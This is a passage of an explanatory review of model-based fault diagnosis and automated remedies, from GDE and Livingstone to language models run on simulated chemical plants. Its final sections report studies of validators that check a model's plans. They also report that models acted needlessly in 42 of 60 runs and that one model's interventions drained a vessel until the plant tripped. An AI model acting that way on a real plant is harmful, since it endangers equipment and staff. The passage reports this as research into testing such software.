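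But the list is also less specific than the table. The table rules out a biased outflow meter, because that would violate the valve equation too. Reiter's theory keeps the meter on the list because it allows a faulty component to behave in any way, so a faulty meter could still give readings that satisfy the valve equation. De Kleer and Williams likewise do not conclude from two matching values that the components that produced them work.

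### Ranking the candidates and choosing a test

Logic leaves four minimal diagnoses for the circuit and no order among them. De Kleer and Williams ranked them by the probability that each component fails. If this is 0.01 for every component and failures are independent, the probability that A1 alone is faulty is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or 0.0096, before any measurement. For A2 and M2 together it is 0.01² × 0.99³, or 0.000097, which is 99 times smaller. Removing the combinations that the measurements contradict and rescaling the rest gives:

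| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| A1 | 47.8% |
| M1 | 47.8% |
| A2 and M2 | 0.5% |
| M2 and M3 | 0.5% |

Most of the remaining 3.4 percent belongs to pairs that contain A1 or M1, such as both of them together.

To separate the two leading candidates, someone has to measure another point in the circuit. GDE chooses the point that is expected to leave the least uncertainty, which it measures as entropy:

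H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the candidates, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is highest when all candidates are equally likely and close to zero when one of them is almost certain. De Kleer and Williams showed that the program doesn't have to work out the new probabilities for every possible result. If every candidate predicts a value for the quantity, the best choice is the one with the lowest score on

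1 + Σ q ln q

where q is the probability of each possible result. A score of 1 means that the measurement would reveal nothing.

X is the output of M1. If only A1 is faulty, M1 works and X is 6. If only M1 is faulty, A1 and M2 work, so X must be 10 − 6 = 4. The two results are about equally likely, so the score is 1 + 2 × (0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.31. For Y, both leading candidates predict 6, which has a probability of 99 percent and gives a score of 0.94. Z is no better, because both candidates predict 6 there too. De Kleer and Williams calculated 0.28 for X, 0.94 for Y and 0.97 for Z. Their figure for X differs slightly from 0.31 because a few candidates, such as A1 and M1 together, predict no value for it.

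So the best next test is to measure X. If it is 4, M1 is certainly faulty. If it is 6, A1 becomes the leading candidate, with a probability of 94 percent. If it is anything else, M1 and at least one other component are faulty, and none of the four minimal diagnoses is sufficient any more.

De Kleer and Williams also followed a harder case from start to finish. They assumed that M2 delivers 2 too little and A2 adds 2 too much, so that the errors cancel in G:

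| Measurement | Leading candidates afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | No fault, 95.1% |
| F = 10 | A1, M1 or M2, 32.3% each |
| G = 12 | A1 or M1, 47.8% each |
| X = 6 | A1, 94.2% |
| Y = 4 | M2 with either A2 or M3, about 49% each |
| Z = 6 | A2 and M2, 97.0% |

After X is measured, the program assigns a 94 percent probability to a fault in adder A1, which works perfectly, and less than 1 percent to the pair that is actually faulty. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping at a threshold such as 90 percent, or a higher one if a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. A technician who stopped at 90 percent here would replace a healthy adder. The calculation is still correct under its assumptions, since most readings like these would come from a faulty A1. But the assumption that components fail independently can be wrong. If one power surge can damage two components at once, double faults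 are much more common than multiplying the separate failure probabilities would indicate.

### Comparison with expert systems

Before these methods, diagnostic programs were usually expert systems, which store rules collected from experienced people. Reiter's example is MYCIN, a well-known medical program. Each rule links a symptom to a likely cause, and the program needs little or no information about how the system being diagnosed is built.

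*Model-based Problem Solving* (Struss, 2008) illustrates the weakness with a car. One rule gives a flat battery as a possible cause when the engine does not start. Another excludes the battery if the lights are on. These rules are sensible for a car with one battery, but in a car with two, the lights may be drawing on one battery while the other, which feeds the starter, is flat. The second rule depends on the wiring of the cars in which mechanics learned it, but it does not mention that wiring, so the program cannot detect that the rule no longer applies.

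A model-based program has a library describing how components such as batteries, wires and lamps behave, and a separate description of how they are connected. To adapt the program to a second car, an engineer changes the description of the connections and keeps the library. The program can therefore diagnose a new design before anyone has seen it fail. Struss notes that nobody would want to gather experience of failures first with aircraft and nuclear power stations.

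The program can also use the model to locate a fault that nobody has listed, because it only has to find that a component's correct behaviour contradicts the readings. M1 might have a melted contact, a manufacturing defect or damage that no engineer has ever seen, and X = 4 would identify M1 as faulty in each case. A program that only matches symptoms to known faults cannot diagnose novel ones, and *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) still lists this as a drawback of methods that require fault models.

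Reiter acknowledged that experience remains useful. GDE's failure probabilities come from experience, and without them it could not rank A1 above the pair A2 and M2.

### Why models of faulty behaviour came back

If a program assumes that a failed component may do anything, it also allows behaviour that is physically impossible. Struss gives another example, a car whose battery feeds the starter, the rear lights and the headlights. The headlights are lit, the rear lights are dark and the starter does not work. A mechanic would suspect the rear lights and the starter. Using only models of correct behaviour, the program finds four conflicts, which have 22 minimal diagnoses. One is the mechanic's, and another is that the battery and the headlights are both broken, although the headlights are lit. This is logically sound, because the model includes no rule that a broken lamp stays dark or that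 a dead battery supplies no voltage.

Struss and Dressler (1989), in *"Physical Negation" Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine*, dealt with this by adding descriptions of how components fail. Their program, GDE+, can prove that a component works by showing that none of its known faults fits the observations. Once the model includes the fact that broken lamps are never lit and similar facts about the other parts, only the mechanic's diagnosis remains.

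This proof holds only if the list of faults is complete. Struss describes a case in which two wires are broken and one of them also touches a live part, so the headlights get current by an unintended route. A program whose list omits that fault would wrongly conclude that the wires are intact. GDE+ thus brings back a milder form of the problem that consistency-based diagnosis was meant to solve.

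In the same year, de Kleer and Williams chose a different compromise in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*. Their program, Sherlock, gives each component several modes, including an "unknown" mode that makes no predictions and therefore never contradicts a reading. Sherlock assigns this mode a low probability, so a lamp that shines without power remains possible but ranks far below a burned-out lamp.

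They illustrate the benefit with three inverters in a row, A, B and C, each of which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input is 0, so the output should be 1, but it is 0. Without fault modes, all three inverters are equally likely to be faulty, and measuring either of the two points between them is equally useful. Now suppose that A and B nearly always fail with their output stuck at 1, and C with its output stuck at 0. A's output should be 1 anyway, so its usual fault would change nothing. B or C is therefore probably faulty, and the best test is to measure the point between them.

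Struss objects that no observation can refute the unknown mode, so a program that includes it can never prove that a component is healthy. A designer therefore has to choose between firmly ruling components out, which an unlisted fault can make wrong, and assigning probabilities, which never fully rule anything out. Probabilities seem safer for equipment that people will inspect anyway, since they can still check an unlikely candidate if the likely ones turn out to be sound. Software that acts by itself has more use for firm exclusions, but is less able to notice when one is wrong.

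### How the number of candidates grows

With n components, each either working or faulty, there are 2ⁿ combinations. The example circuit has 32, but a circuit with 400 components has about 10¹²⁰. Including different fault modes increases the number further. Sherlock's largest test circuits had 400 gates with four modes each, which gives 4⁴⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴¹.

In practice, one to three faults usually explain the symptoms. A system of 400 components has 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million groups of three, which is large but manageable, and conflicts eliminate most of these without individual tests. De Kleer and Williams expected the work to grow with the square or cube of the number of components in typical cases, but conceded that even the number of minimal diagnoses can grow exponentially in the worst case. For example, ten conflicts of three components each, with no components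 in common, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal diagnoses.

Sherlock avoids this by searching for the most probable candidates first. It usually keeps about five, ignores any that are less than a hundredth as likely as the best one, and can stop when its list covers 75 percent of the total probability. A rare fault may therefore be missing from the list until further measurements rule out the common ones. Another approach is to treat groups of components as modules and look inside a module only when it appears in a conflict. Struss warns that this needs extra models of the modules, which engineers can seldom reuse in another system.

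Faster computers have raised these limits but not removed them. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) describes the same exponential search space, and still calls finding conflicts and then their hitting sets a common way to compute diagnoses. It also lists methods that convert the model in advance into a form that is faster to use, and methods that search at random.

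### Time and noise

The circuit is also an easy case because its values are exact and don't change. GDE assumed that no component's behaviour depends on time, which excludes memory elements and intermittent faults. In *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, Hamscher and Davis (1987) regarded the diagnosis of simple static devices as essentially solved. The difficult devices, in their view, were those that change over time, are complex, or fail in ways the program does not consider.

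Struss shows that diagnosing a changing system doesn't always require a full simulation. In one example, a driver parks on a hill, applies the parking brake and comes back ten minutes later to find the car 50 metres further down, against a wall. The car was standing still in both observations, so each on its own is consistent with a working brake. But the car must have moved in between, which a working brake would have prevented. A diagnostic program can infer the movement from the two positions without knowing when the car started to roll or how fast it went.

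Noise is a more serious problem for a plant. The program must decide definitely whether a reading contradicts a prediction, and with real instruments it does this by comparing a residual with a threshold. A false alarm therefore creates a false conflict. In the leaking tank, suppose one noisy reading also pushes the valve equation's residual over its threshold. This adds a conflict between the valve, the outflow meter and the level sensor. The leak alone, which is the correct diagnosis, no longer hits both conflicts, so the program drops it from the list of single faults and includes it only in combination with a faulty valve.

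### When the model is wrong

De Kleer and Williams state the basic assumption that in troubleshooting the model is "presumed to be correct", and every difference between it and the device counts as a fault in the device. Suppose the model of the example circuit is wrong because all five components work, but someone has connected M1 to the second input instead of the first. M1 then multiplies 2 by 2, so X is 4, F is 10 and G is 12. F and G are the same as before, so the program produces the same four diagnoses and recommends measuring X. When X measures 4, the program concludes with certainty that M1 is faulty, but replacing M1 does not change the readings.

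No extra measurement at these points would correct the mistake, because the program does not treat the wrong connection as a possible fault. Reiter acknowledged that his theory cannot handle bridge faults, in which current crosses between two points that should be separate, because it needs a fixed list of components that might fail. An engineer can add possible unwanted connections to the list, but each one enlarges the search, and the list will include only those that someone thought of.

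Process plants are especially prone to this problem. Struss points out that engineers often cannot easily describe a chemical plant as a fixed set of components, and that the cause of a disturbance may be a substance that should not be there. At the Ohio refinery, a program whose model omitted the open bypass line would have had no route for naphtha to reach the fuel gas drum, and it might have identified a level gauge as faulty. If the model had assumed that the drum held a mixture of water and amine, the program would also have misread a working gauge, as the operators did.

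A program that considers only broken parts would also miss the valve that an operator had opened. Struss describes a useful extension in which the program also treats the state of each component as unknown, so "this valve is open" becomes a possible hypothesis. The program could then have considered the open valve if the model included the pipe behind it.

Researchers have recently begun to use language models to reduce the work of writing such models. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) uses a language model with document retrieval to build a logic model of a system, stored as a network of linked facts. In medicine, *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (2025) combines a language model with a logic solver that checks and explains its diagnoses. Language models sometimes invent conclusions,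 and a solver can reject those that contradict the logic model, but it cannot check whether the logic model matches the plant. If the drawings leave out a bypass line, a language model that works from them will probably leave it out too, and someone will still have to inspect the pipes to find it.

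## Theory: from a diagnosis to an action taken without the operator

A correct diagnosis identifies the faulty part but usually leaves more than one possible response. If the example tank leaks, an operator can let in more water to hold the level, empty the tank for repair, or keep the plant running and watch the tank. The choice depends on what the plant has to deliver, which other parts still work, how long the plant can wait and whether the operator could undo the action later. Software that acts by itself needs all this information in a form it can calculate with. It also needs spare equipment, because it can't work around a faulty part that has no substitute.

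### Tolerating a fault or responding to it

Fault-tolerant control keeps a system working acceptably after a component has failed. Jiang's *Fault-tolerant Control Systems* (2005) divides it into passive and active approaches.

A passive system has one fixed controller, which the designer has checked against a list of possible failures. Suppose two identical valves feed the tank and receive the same command, and each can pass the full 0.10 m³/min. If one fails closed, the level sinks a little, the controller opens the other valve wider, and the level recovers without anything having to detect the fault. But with only one valve working, the same change in command changes the inflow half as much, so a controller tuned for two valves responds only half as strongly. Jiang points out that a single controller suits each failure less well as the list grows, and that the design is not guaranteed to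 handle failures outside the list.

An active system changes its control in response to a diagnosis. Sometimes it only has to adjust the controller. If the tank's single inlet valve starts to move half as far as it should, doubling the command is enough. If the valve jams while passing 0.12 m³/min, adjusting the controller doesn't help, and the software has to restructure the control loop by using a different actuator. It could control the level with the outlet valve, but it would have to reverse the control rule because opening this valve lowers the level. Raising the outlet's capacity c from 0.10 to 0.12 would hold the water at 1 m instead of letting it rise to 1.44 m.

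Restructuring can also deal with a failed sensor. If the level sensor stops working, the software can calculate the level from the outflow, as h = (q₂/c)², and give the controller this value instead. The plant keeps running, but the software can no longer use the valve equation to detect a blocked valve, because it now needs that equation to calculate the level. If the valve slowly loses a tenth of its capacity, the calculated level stays at 1 m while the real level rises to 1.23 m.

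Jiang considers actuator faults the harder kind, because actuators limit what any controller can achieve. He advises using the remaining actuators to bring the system to a safe state rather than overworking them to complete the mission. Much of the early research came from aviation. In 1977, an elevator on a Delta Air Lines L-1011 jammed at 19 degrees up. The pilot did not know what had failed, but found a way to fly with the remaining controls and landed safely. Engineers wanted flight software that could do the same.

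### Livingstone: one model for diagnosis and repair

*A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) described Livingstone, a program that turns sensor readings into commands. Williams and Nayak wrote it at NASA's Ames Research Center, and NASA chose it for the Deep Space One probe.

The main example is the engine system of the Saturn probe Cassini. Pressurised helium pushes fuel and oxidiser through a network of valves to either of two engines. The network includes latch valves, which can open and close repeatedly, and pyro valves, which can change position only once and take much more power to operate.

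Livingstone's model gives each component a set of modes and rules for moving between them. The driver that passes commands to a valve, for example, can be on, off, resettable or failed. It passes on a command to open the valve when it is on, but not when it is off. A reset command repairs a resettable driver but not a failed one. The model uses coarse values such as "open" and "closed" instead of exact numbers. Small errors in the model therefore cause few false diagnoses, but a small loss of capacity in a valve may go undetected.

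The first task, mode identification, is to find the likeliest state of the spacecraft that fits the readings. At each step every component makes either its normal transition or a failure transition. Livingstone looks for the combinations with the highest probability given the readings:

p(transitions | readings) ∝ p(readings | transitions) × p(transitions)

The first factor on the right is 0 if the transitions contradict the readings and 1 if they fully predict them. Williams and Nayak acknowledged that the cases in between are hard to estimate. The search starts from the assumption that everything worked. If that contradicts the readings, the program extracts a conflict, as GDE did, and considers only combinations that change at least one component in that conflict.

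Suppose the software opens the valves to the left engine and the accelerometer registers no thrust. Assume a failure probability of 0.002 for the engine and 0.001 each for the fuel valve, the oxidiser valve and the accelerometer. If we ignore double failures, there is a 40 percent chance that the engine has failed and a 20 percent chance for each of the other three.

The second task, mode reconfiguration, is to find the command with the lowest penalty that restores the goal. The command must work in every state on mode identification's list. Here, switching to the right engine would produce thrust whichever of the four parts had failed, so the program doesn't need to identify the failed part. Several sets of valves lead to the right engine. Because firing pyro valves carries a high penalty, the search selects the route that fires only two of them and opens latch valves for the rest.

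Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components, averaging 3.5 modes each. That gives about 10⁴³ combinations of modes, but in seven failure scenarios the program examined at most 16 to find the fault and at most 20 to find a remedy. The two searches together took 3 to 12 seconds on a workstation of the time. Spacecraft carry few sensors because extra ones add weight, so the program always kept two or three diagnoses.

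This speed depends on looking only one step ahead. If a valve driver is off, one command has to switch it on before another can open the valve, so Livingstone cannot find the repair in a single search. It relied on two other programs, a planner and an executive, to divide such tasks into steps. The command is also certain to work only for the diagnoses on the list, which may not include a rare fault.

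In *Application of a Model-based Reconfiguration Approach for the ISS COLUMBUS Environmental Control*, Kelm, Balzereit and colleagues apply a similar method to the air system of the Columbus laboratory on the International Space Station. A separate program first identifies the broken parts. Their program then writes the goals and constraints as a logical formula and searches for settings of eight on/off inputs that satisfy it. If none exist, the system may have to shut down. In one example, a cooling core and a fan have failed and the cabin has reached 30 °C. Cooling the cabin requires switching on the second core and setting a valve to direct air through it.

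The rule for this is correct in words, but the formula joins the requirements for the two cores with "or" instead of "and". Once the first core is off, its half of the formula is automatically true, which satisfies the whole formula, so the solver could switch on the second core and leave the air flowing through the first. This is probably a misprint, but the same error in working software would make the remedy useless even when the diagnosis was correct.

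### The time budget

A remedy has to take effect before the fault reaches a protective limit. Four activities share the available time:

detection + diagnosis + decision + actuation < distance to the limit ÷ rate of change

Suppose the tank's level is 0.5 m above its lower limit and falls at 0.01 m/min, as it does with a leak of 0.02 m³/min and no level control. The level reaches the limit in 50 minutes. A monitor that tests the residual once a minute and waits for three threshold crossings in a row takes just over three minutes to detect the leak. An operator then has about 45 minutes to check the diagnosis, choose a remedy and carry it out. That may not be enough, since the operators in Ohio took 55 minutes to find the source of the naphtha.

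If the fault is a hundred times faster, the level falls at 1 m/min and reaches the limit in 30 seconds. A monitor that runs once a minute might not run before then. One that runs every second needs three seconds to record three crossings. A diagnosis program as slow as Livingstone in its slowest scenario would need another 12 seconds, leaving 15 for a valve to close. Giving the operator 30 seconds to veto the action would use up all the available time. A person cannot realistically diagnose the fault in time, so the designer can either delegate the response to software or leave it to the protective system.

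Some real emergencies are this fast. Jiang cites the crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in 1979, in which the pilot had about 15 seconds to react. Later analysis indicated that the right action in that time could have saved the aircraft.

A designer can sometimes extend the time budget, which Jiang calls "buying time". Suppose the tank leaks 0.08 m³/min. With a fixed inflow, the level falls at 0.04 m/min and reaches the limit in 12.5 minutes. If an ordinary level controller raises the inflow from 0.10 to its maximum of 0.15 m³/min, the level falls at only 0.015 m/min and takes 33 minutes to reach the limit. (Both times ignore the slight drop in outflow as the level falls.) The controller needs no diagnosis to do this. In a hybrid system, passive control likewise keeps the plant stable while slower software works out a better response.

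### Faults that look alike for ever

More time helps only if later readings will distinguish the possible faults. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan defined this property, called diagnosability, for systems modeled as sequences of events, such as "open valve" or "pressure lost". A fault is diagnosable if, within some fixed number of events after it happens, the recorded events fit only histories that include the fault.

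To state this formally, let s be a history that ends with the fault f, let t be any continuation, and let P(w) be the part of a history w that the instruments record. The fault is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, for every s, t and possible history w,

if t has at least n events and P(w) = P(st), then w contains f

*Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of a heating system with a pump and a valve. One sensor measures pressure at the pump and another the flow through the valve. If the pump fails and stays off, the pressure sensor shows it. But with the pump off there is no flow whether the valve is open or closed, so a valve that is stuck closed gives the same readings as a working one. The table follows one heating cycle with the failed pump, first with the flow sensor and then with a sensor for the valve stem's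 position.

| Command | Flow, working valve | Flow, stuck valve | Stem, working valve | Stem, stuck valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open valve | None | None | Up | Down |
| Start pump | None | None | Up | Down |
| Close valve | None | None | Down | Down |
| Stop pump | None | None | Down | Down |

The two flow columns stay identical however often the cycle repeats, but the stem columns differ at the first command. Replacing the flow sensor with the stem sensor therefore makes the system diagnosable without increasing the number of instruments.

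A better algorithm cannot make up for the missing reading. If a working valve and a stuck one require different actions, the designer cannot safely delegate the choice to software until the plant has a sensor that distinguishes them. If the same action suits both, as with the engine switch in Livingstone, the ambiguity does no harm. Software could also test the valve by starting a standby pump and checking whether water flows, but this is a poor test if running a pump against a closed valve is dangerous.

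The controller's behaviour can also prevent a diagnosis. In another version of the heating system, the controller can fail in a way that keeps the heating on permanently. It then never tells the valve to close, so nobody can find out whether the valve is stuck open. Sampath and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a diagnosis only after a command has tested the faulty part. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) goes further and proposes designing the controller and the diagnostic program together.

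Designers can check for diagnosability before they build the system. The original method constructs a diagnoser, a program that tracks every state the system could be in and which faults would have led there. The method then searches the diagnoser for loops in which a faulty and a fault-free explanation can both continue forever. The heating system's model had 130 states and its diagnoser had 245, but in the worst case the diagnoser grows exponentially with the size of the model. *Polynomial-time verification of diagnosability of partially observed discrete-event systems* (Yoo and Lafortune, 2002) presents a test that avoids this growth.

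Even a diagnosable fault can be diagnosed too late. *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems* (Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune, 2008) adds two conditions for acting safely. The diagnosis must come before any forbidden event, and there must be at least one event between the two that the software can block. In the paper's example, a pump must not start while its valves are closed, and the main valve can stick shut. The normal routine opens the valve, then starts the pump. If the pressure stays high after the command to open, the software diagnoses a stuck valve. It blocks the start command and hands over to a second controller, which releases the pressure through a safety valve and then uses a spare valve. If the pressure sensor responded only once the pump was running, the fault would still be diagnosable, but the forbidden event would already have happened.

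*Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* extends the first condition to plants with several diagnostic programs, at least one of which must detect the fault in time. When diagnosis would come too late, predicting the fault may still leave time to act. *Combining Online Diagnosis and Prognosis for Safe Controllability* combines diagnosis and prediction in one theory.

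### Acting on a wrong diagnosis

Once software acts without waiting for an operator, every false alarm has the full cost of the action. Suppose that shutting down the tank unnecessarily costs $20,000, and that shutting it down in time for a real leak saves $100,000. If p is the probability that the leak is real, shutting down is worthwhile when

p × 100,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000

or when p is above 17 percent. The three-sigma test from the tank example gives about four false alarms a day, or 1,400 a year. If the tank really leaks once a year, fewer than one alarm in a thousand is genuine. Acting on all of them would cost $28 million a year to save $100,000.

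Requiring three crossings in a row gives about one false alarm a century, and 99 percent of confirmed alarms are then real. The extra two minutes fit easily when 50 minutes are available, but not when only 30 seconds are, unless the instruments take readings more often. The rule protects against random noise but not against a lasting error in the model.

A wrong action can also remove the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. Suppose again that the level sensor reads 1 m when the real level is 0.8 m. The outflow is then only 0.089 m³/min, and a partly blocked valve would give the same readings. If the software diagnoses a blocked valve, it opens the outlet valve about 12 percent wider. The outflow returns to 0.10 m³/min, the value the valve equation predicts for 1 m, and the residual returns to zero. The repair appears to have worked, but the sensor is still wrong and the water is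 only 0.3 m above the lower limit instead of 0.5 m. The next leak of 0.02 m³/min would leave 30 minutes to respond instead of 50. An operator who had received the same wrong diagnosis as advice might have looked into the tank before adjusting the valve.

Jiang warns that noise and time pressure make wrong or late decisions quite likely in active systems, and that a wrong decision can be worse than no decision. Hybrid designs limit the damage. In one that Jiang describes, the control loop remains stable whatever the diagnostic program concludes, and a correct diagnosis serves only to improve performance. This keeps a misdiagnosis from destabilizing an aircraft, but it cannot undo an irreversible action. If Livingstone switched engines because of a faulty accelerometer, the spacecraft would have used up two pyro valves to replace a working engine.

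## Tests on simulated faults: finding the cause and choosing the remedy

Anyone who creates a fault in a simulator knows what it is and when it began, and can repeat it with a different program in charge. In real plants, serious faults are rare, each happens once, and investigators may never agree on the cause. Most measurements of how often software finds the right fault therefore come from simulators and test rigs, as do most tests of whether it can choose a remedy.

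### The Tennessee Eastman process

The most widely used test plant is a computer simulation of a real industrial process, which two engineers, Downs and Vogel, published in 1993. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) describes the plant's five main units, including a reactor and a compressor, which handle eight substances. A standard test run lasts 48 hours, with a reading every three minutes. The plant runs normally for eight hours, and then one of about 20 faults begins.

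*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) sorts 21 of these faults by type. Seven are sudden changes, such as a loss of feed pressure, five are random variations, three are sticking valves, and one is a slow drift in reaction speed. The other five have no description. Some faults upset the whole plant, while others barely change the readings. Faults 3 and 9 change only the temperature of one feed stream, and researchers have struggled with them for decades. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) still uses both as test cases, and makes detection harder by putting the fault in only one of ten simulated plants.

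Scores from the 1990s and 2000s are now mainly of historical interest. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) reports one of the highest recent scores. Its method learns how each valve normally affects the plant and looks for a valve whose effect has changed. It picked the right valve in 248 of 249 cases when feed pressure dropped, and in all 249 when a cooling valve stuck. But it compared the effects of only two valves, and the 249 cases are 83 simulated runs, each assessed by three versions of the model. Every estimate also uses 19 hours of readings, which is fast enough for planning maintenance on a sticking valve but far too slow for an operator who has 50 minutes to respond.

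Scores are lower when the program has to choose among many faults in a plant whose settings have changed. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) uses a version with 28 faults and six operating modes. A classifier not adapted to the mode under test was right 79 percent of the time on average, ranging from 67 to 89 percent across modes. This is the baseline that methods for transferring knowledge between modes try to beat. It is also a fair indication of accuracy when a plant changes its operating conditions and nobody retrains the software.

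### Competitions on a spacecraft power system

For a long time researchers tested each method on a system of their own choosing. Feldman, Kurtoglu and colleagues noted in *Empirical Evaluation of Diagnostic Algorithm Performance Using a Generic Framework* that few studies had compared different approaches on the same system under identical conditions. NASA's Ames Research Center had a system suitable for such comparisons, a test rig called ADAPT with the batteries, relays, circuit breakers and loads of a spacecraft's power supply. The hardware is real, but the testers introduce the faults themselves, so they know the correct diagnosis.

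*A Framework for Systematic Benchmarking of Monitoring and Diagnostic Systems* (Kurtoglu, Mengshoel and Poll, 2008) sets out what is needed to compare such systems fairly, including a catalogue of faults, a library of test scenarios and 13 performance measures. Such measures cover false alarms, missed faults, components wrongly identified as faulty, and the time and computing power needed to reach a diagnosis. Combining them into a single ranking requires weighting each one, and the choice of weights can change which system ranks first.

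Ames and the research company PARC held the first contest in 2009. *First International Diagnosis Competition* (Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2009) reports that twelve programs competed in three tracks and that the organisers scored them on recordings that differed from the sample data. ProADAPT performed best on ADAPT. It represented the power system as a network of probabilities linking each component's state to the sensor readings.

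Some of the faults produced the same readings, so they were impossible to tell apart. On the forum of the DX Competition (2011), the organisers confirmed that ADAPT-Lite, a smaller version of the system, had four sets of such faults, called ambiguity groups. The cause is the choice of sensors, as with the stuck valve in the heating system, so a low score on these faults is little evidence against the software.

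### Language models as diagnosticians

Since about 2024, researchers have also tried giving the readings to a general-purpose language model. The model can combine them with manuals and maintenance notes, and explain its answer in words. It can also use the output of a conventional diagnostic program as evidence.

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, measured what that combination achieves. Seven current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each diagnosed 150 Tennessee Eastman runs. They had to choose among six classes, and received a summary of the readings and a description of the plant. They then diagnosed the same runs again with the answer of a specialist program, a simple statistical classifier trained on earlier runs:

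| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models that see the specialist's answer | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Best possible choice between the first and third | 92.8% |

The specialist's advice helped the models, but a plant would have done better using the specialist alone. The main reason was that the models often kept wrong answers despite correct advice. In the 295 cases where the model was initially wrong and the specialist was right, the model kept a wrong answer in 140. Models gave up a correct diagnosis for the specialist's wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases. Explicitly instructing the models to weigh the two sources did not remove the gap.

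Kim chose a specialist that made enough mistakes to leave the combination room for improvement, so conventional software can do better than 83 percent. The gap between 77 and 93 percent is more useful, because the two sources made different mistakes and a better rule for choosing between the sources could have corrected most of those mistakes.

### Acting on the Tennessee Eastman plant

A wrong diagnosis matters less if the remedy works anyway. Livingstone, for example, could switch engines without identifying which part had failed. To find out how much a wrong diagnosis matters, testers have to let the software act and then follow what happens to the plant.

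Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, did this with the Tennessee Eastman plant. The supervisory software called a language model at each new alarm and at regular intervals, and gave it a summary of readings, trends and the time left before each limit was reached. The model chose one of 12 listed diagnoses and one action. It could change nine set values, switch on two ready-made control schemes, start one of four procedures such as a 25 percent cut in production, shut the plant down or do nothing. It could not control the valves directly.

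Each of the 13 scenarios ran three times with different measurement noise. With regulatory control alone, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. It never tripped with Claude Sonnet 5 set to reason at length, or with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which cost about seven cents a run. It tripped once with Sonnet 5 set to reason less and twice with GLM-5.2.

The result is impressive because these models had no training on the plant, but the faults did not require much insight. A fixed table of rules, such as reducing production when pressure becomes critical, also kept the plant running in every case. The remedy was usually to switch on one of the two control schemes that an expert had designed for this plant, which were left off in the test. The rule table could do this without diagnosing the fault.

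The language model's advantage was in diagnosis. It named the cause in all 15 dangerous runs, whereas the rule table did so in two. The scoring was lenient, because a run counted as correct if any of up to 12 successive diagnoses was right. The models' final diagnoses were correct less often.

Each proposed recovery action had to pass a validator before the software carried it out. The validator compared the action with fixed limits and, for most actions, also simulated the next six hours. When Alhazmi removed the validator, Sonnet 5 still kept all 39 runs within limits. The validator did not prevent any of the three trips across the four model configurations, because every action in those runs had passed. In one of them, GLM-5.2 mistook a disturbance that would have corrected itself for a compound fault, and its interventions, each of which looked acceptable on its own, drained a vessel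 until the plant tripped.

In 42 of the 60 runs that required no intervention, a model intervened anyway, although only that one case did serious harm. Plant staff would probably notice lost production before they noticed a trip. In the dangerous runs, Sonnet 5 kept one of the main feeds about 19 percent below the level the expert's controller used.

### A simulated acetone plant with 20 fault scenarios

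The validator made no difference with a strong model and ready-made remedies. It mattered more in *OperAItor*, in which Vyas and Mercangöz tested smaller models on a simulated plant without ready-made remedies. In this plant, a reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column purifies the acetone. Vapour from the top of the column condenses and collects in a drum. One pump returns part of this liquid to the column as reflux, and another draws off the rest as product.

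The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pairs of pumps, each with one running and one in reserve. Its protective system has 11 functions, six of which stop the plant. The 20 scenarios draw on ten faults, including stopped pumps, a restricted valve, a biased pressure sensor, a leaking drum and a loss of condenser cooling. Ten scenarios have one fault each, and the others combine two or three. Without supervisory software, 18 of the 20 end with the plant stopping.

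After a statistical monitor detects a disturbance, a diagnosis module ranks the possible faults. The software then looks up the suspected equipment in a network of linked facts about the plant, and a language model writes a plan of up to three commands. These can change a set value or the production rate, start a reserve pump, or request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling. The protective system can override any command.

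Vyas and Mercangöz compared three ways of ranking possible faults at the moment of detection. A program with fixed symptom lists put a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios. GPT-5 nano did so in 15 and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three methods ranked a true fault in the top three every time. Most errors involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted hydrogen vent and a biased pressure sensor. A person using the top three as advice would nearly always see a true fault among them, but software that acts on the first entry would start from a wrong diagnosis in up to six of the 20 scenarios.

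### Five ways to check a plan

Every plan first goes through a basic check that its commands exist and stay within permitted ranges. In the simplest of the five configurations, the first plan that passes takes effect. The others add a validator, and the model may revise a rejected plan up to three times:

- A language-model judge is a second call to the same model. It reads the plan and the evidence and decides whether the one suits the other. It does not calculate any effects, and it may share the misunderstanding that led to the plan.
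- A digital twin is a running copy of the plant that starts from the plant's current state. It simulates the plan for 30 minutes and accepts it if operation returns to normal without a trip or a new high-priority alarm. If no plan achieves this, the software applies the best one, provided that it beats doing nothing.
- A set of rules, called ADMIT, examines the justification for the plan. The model has to cite readings that are really in the plant's log, name the hazard and follow the required procedure. The rules also check that the command is permissible in the plant's current condition, but they do not predict its effects.
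- The fifth configuration uses the same rules and adds a 30-minute simulation.

The simulation in the fifth configuration measures how close each quantity comes to its limit. For an upper limit L, a normal value s₀ and a projected value s, the margin is

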